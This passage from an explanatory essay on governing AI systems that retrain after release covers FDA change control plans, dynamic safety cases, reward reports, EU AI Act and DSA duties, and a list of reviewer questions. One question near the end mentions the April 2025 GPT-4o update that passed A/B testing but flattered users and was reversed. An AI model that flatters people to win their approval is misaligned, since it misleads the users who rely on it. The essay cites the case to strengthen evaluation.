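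This requires a full assessment of every version. If each assessment takes a month, the operator can release at most 12 versions a year, which might suit a lender but not a feed that retrains every night. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the burden of reassessment often leads makers of medical AI in Europe to sell static models, whose accuracy can decline as patients and clinical practice change.

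Freezing a model has the longest record of the available methods, but mostly with products that don't learn. It also solves only part of the problem, because people keep responding to a frozen model. The overdose score, for example, could drive patients from doctor to doctor even if it were never retrained. A safety case for a frozen system therefore still needs an expiry date and assumptions about users.

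### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical software get approval for a range of future changes when they first apply to sell a product. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan include:

- a description of the planned changes and the performance they should achieve
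- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the maker will limit the risks

The guidance covers software that updates itself as well as software that people update. A maker that follows its plan doesn't need a new application for each change. A maker that departs from its plan will probably need a new application for any significant change, and the FDA can seize the product or seek an injunction.

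Few makers had such plans at first. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports them for 28 of the 168 AI devices (16.7%) that the agency authorised in 2024.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes one update made under a plan. The updated system, Fibresolve, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease, from CT scans. The new version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The researchers, some of them from the company that makes Fibresolve, ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version detected 44.6% of the patients with the disease, compared with 41.0% for the old one, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the others, compared with 86.6%. These gains could be due to chance, but the plan didn't require an improvement.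 It required the new version to meet the same overall targets as the original, and neither figure could fall by more than 10 percentage points. The new version met the targets, and the data made a fall of even 2 points unlikely.

The update shows that a plan can work for a single foreseen change to a model that doesn't learn in use. It provides little evidence about feedback, because the test measured historical risk using patient records from 2005 to 2018, before Fibresolve could have influenced anyone's treatment. Comparing the update with the originally authorised version was a sensible precaution, because small losses could otherwise build up from one version to the next, as they could with chat assistants.

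Freyer and colleagues object that these plans cover only changes a maker can anticipate and don't suit open-ended learning. The news feed's operator can anticipate the nightly retraining but not what the ranker will learn from it. Specifying only the retraining procedure would permit almost any result, so the plan should also set limits on the harm measure in live use.

### Updating the case continuously

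Another approach is a dynamic safety case, which is continually revised with data from the live system. An early example, *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017), describes an underwater vehicle whose software chooses a new configuration during operation, verifies that it meets the requirements, and adds the result to the case's argument.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) attaches a confidence level to each claim. Subjective logic divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. The paper's rule raises confidence while the system stays within its safety limits and lowers it promptly after a violation. The rule favours a quick response to danger over an exact calculation of probability, so a confidence of 0.95 doesn't mean that the system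 has a 95% chance of being safe. Herd and Heinemann demonstrated the rule in a simulation of a driving function that detects cones at roadworks.

A rule like this could mislead the operator of the news feed. If the carry-over were 90% and the operator renewed the case in June, the share of users who see harmful stories would stay below 2.6% until September. The operator's confidence would rise for eight months while the harm grew, and would peak just before the share exceeded the limit. *CUBICS* (2026) identifies a related weakness in monitors, which usually report whether a system has violated a limit but not how likely it is to fail. The operator should therefore update its confidence using the trend as well as violations.

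A dynamic safety case, which is updated continuously, needs reliable live measurements and an independent reviewer to check the revised argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes software that updates the case after each round of design or testing, an outside validator, and a registry of approved versions. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) reviews projects in which monitoring can trigger a new safety evaluation. These designs are useful, but they don't establish that dynamic safety cases prevent harm. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) warns that the confidence estimates in such cases may not reflect real conditions when there is little evidence from live use.

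*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that records what a system is optimising for, what its designers expect to happen, and how those expectations change after release. The document's six sections cover the system's details, goals, relationship with institutions and the people affected, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. The maintenance section sets a date for the next review, lists events that require an earlier one, and logs changes and the reasons for them.

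"Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning" uses BlenderBot 3 as its main example, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022 and designed to improve from users' feedback. The chatbot's Reward Report raises questions such as how often Meta will retrain the model, what outputs would make the designers take it offline, and who could veto its operation. The example shows that a team can fill in the template for a real system, but not that doing so reduces harm. A Reward Report also isn't a safety case, because it need not argue that the system is safe. But a safety case could draw on the report's assumptions and its dated record of which ones turned out to be false.

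The news feed's operator could combine the methods. It could get approval to retrain the model nightly within limits, re-estimate the carry-over every month, and freeze the model if an event invalidates the safety case.

### The law in late 2026

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act (2024) explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any such loops with suitable measures. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the developer determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The FDA takes a similar approach.

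Neither duty applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law adopted in July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Freyer and colleagues give August 2028 as the new date for medical devices.

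Article 15(4) is also narrow. It concerns biased outputs, so it might not cover a video app that kept every teenager up later and harmed them all equally. An ordinary news feed isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The Digital Services Act covers feeds, but its strictest duties apply only to services with about 45 million monthly users in the EU:

| Article | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
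| 34 | Assess systemic risks every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on them, including how its recommender systems contribute |
| 35 | Take reasonable and proportionate measures against those risks, such as testing and adapting its algorithms |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year, and respond to the auditor's recommendations |

The invented feed, with 10 million users in one country, would fall outside both sets of duties. The largest platforms are audited yearly, but a ranker that retrains every night goes through 365 versions between audits. TikTok's auditors couldn't verify whether the system had changed during their audit, so it is unclear which version their opinion applies to.

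The European Commission's fine on X shows that it will penalise a platform for withholding data. But that case concerned transparency, so it doesn't show whether regulators can tell a good forecast of a feedback loop from a bad one. To judge such a forecast, an auditor would need the platform's dated forecasts, its logs and the results from a holdout.

### Responsibility when users shape the outcome

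In 2021, Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Facebook, published an essay called *You and the Algorithm: It Takes Two to Tango*. According to Matias and Wright, who disagree with him, Clegg argued that the company bears less responsibility for how its algorithms behave because predictable algorithms are responding to unpredictable people. By their account, he thought Facebook should monitor users more closely and enforce rules on them, and governments shouldn't regulate the algorithms. Clegg is right that users matter, as Instagram found when its restrictions on self-harm searches backfired.

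An operator can estimate the total harm without predicting what will happen to each user, just as an insurer can estimate how many drivers will crash without knowing which ones. The operator also chooses which signals the ranker learns from and how often to retrain it, and can run a holdout, which no user can do. An operator that can't predict how its system will behave has no basis for claiming that the system is safe.

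Unpredictability could still protect companies in court. Matias and Wright note that the US government may struggle to prove deception if an algorithm's creators can't reliably predict what it will do. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) connects learning from feedback with product liability and the legal test of foreseeability, and argues that documentation would clarify who is responsible. A dated record of assumptions and warnings would make it harder for a company to claim later that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

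### Whether the necessary knowledge exists

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argued in *Stewardship of Global Collective Behavior* (2021) that scientists lack the framework to answer even basic questions from technology companies and regulators. Matias and Wright report that Bak-Coleman's group thought it was impossible to tell whether a given algorithm would promote or hinder the spread of misinformation.

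The experiments on X's and Meta's feeds, published since then, have answered some questions of this kind, but only for the algorithms in use at the time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues therefore still seem right about general predictions. But a safety case that covers one feed until 30 June requires much less knowledge than a theory of how algorithms affect misinformation.

Some general knowledge about how changing algorithms behave already exists in conditional form, although Rob Kitchin and others doubt that any is possible. The best argument for their view is that both sides of the loop keep changing, so a finding can go out of date before anyone uses it. But if a system fits the assumptions of Perdomo and colleagues, retraining will settle when the data respond weakly enough to the model, whatever the platform or year. The tester still has to measure how strongly people respond to each system.

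According to Matias and Wright, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan is more optimistic about algorithms. He argues that people's consistent habits may be the greater obstacle to equality, so giving algorithms more power could be better. His argument is plausible for a fixed rule that someone can inspect and correct, but less convincing for an algorithm that relearns the same habits from people every night.

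Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators shouldn't wait for better knowledge before acting. In a complex system, early action may prevent a harm that later action can't, just as border closures work best before a disease spreads. The Instagram case is the strongest objection, because an early measure based on a wrong idea of how people would respond can make things worse. Regulators can reduce this risk by choosing reversible measures that produce evidence, such as a holdout or a limit on how fast a new ranker reaches more users.

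### The case for bans

Matias and Wright think a ban is appropriate when a system's harms far outweigh its benefits and nobody has found a way to manage those harms. In 2020, a Californian city became the first in the United States to ban predictive policing, on the grounds that it amplifies injustice. Matias and Wright call the city Santa Clara, but it was probably Santa Cruz. The urn model supports that concern about injustice, and the evaluation of Chicago's list found no clear reduction in shootings that might have outweighed the harm.

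The strongest argument against a ban is that it can remove the software but leave the feedback loop. A police commander who sends patrols wherever officers made the most arrests last month creates the same feedback that the urn model describes, without logs that an auditor could examine. Bans can also remove protection. Matias and Wright note that algorithms that moderate online content have known problems with discrimination, but banning them could expose millions of people to violence and racist threats. A city considering a ban should therefore ask what will replace the algorithm and test the replacement for the same harm.

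### Who sets the harm measure

The news feed's safety case depends on what counts as a harmful story, and the operator might count only stories that break its rules. Suppose that 1% of users are recovering from eating disorders, and that diet stories harm them without breaking any rule. Such a count would miss those stories. Even if the operator included them, a rise from 10% to 40% in the share of this group who see them each week would raise the figure for all users by only 0.3 percentage points, so the feed could stay within its limit. Someone from that group would probably have asked the operator to measure the group's exposure separately.

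Matias and Wright argue that affected communities should be equal partners in assessing these systems. In Chicago, researchers and community organisations worked with young people formerly involved in gangs to develop an alternative to the police list. Gilbert and colleagues suggest giving a defined group of people the formal power to demand an audit. The National Academies propose wider use of review boards like those that approve research on human subjects. These boards could examine a plan before release and again as it changes.

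A panel can't represent every user, and its members may not notice if they are being harmed slowly. In the experiment with moving dots, people underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them. The panel is therefore best placed to decide which harms count and how much is acceptable, while the tester measures whether those harms are occurring. The panel should decide before seeing the results, and the operator should publish its reasons if it overrules the panel.

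### Questions for a reviewer

1. What exactly will stay below what limit, for whom, and until when? "The system is safe" is not an answer, because no evidence could show it to be false.
2. Who chose the harm measure and the limit, and did the people at risk have any power to change them?
3. Which changes can the system make without a new assessment, and does the plan limit their effects as well as the procedure?
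4. Did the evidence come from people who were responding to the system, or from records that it hadn't influenced? Stored records alone can't show how strong the feedback is.
5. How many rounds of retraining did the test cover, and was the harm still rising when it ended?
6. Which assumption about users would break the claim if it were wrong, and by how much would it have to be wrong?
7. Did the tests include a measure that doesn't depend on users' approval? The April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well in its A/B test, but OpenAI had to reverse it within days of release because it flattered people.
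8. What would the operator's monitoring show if the claim were failing slowly, and how much harm would occur before an alarm?
9. Who can stop the retraining or restore an earlier version, and have they ever practised it?
10. Which of the developer's earlier forecasts came true, and where are the dated records of the ones that didn't?
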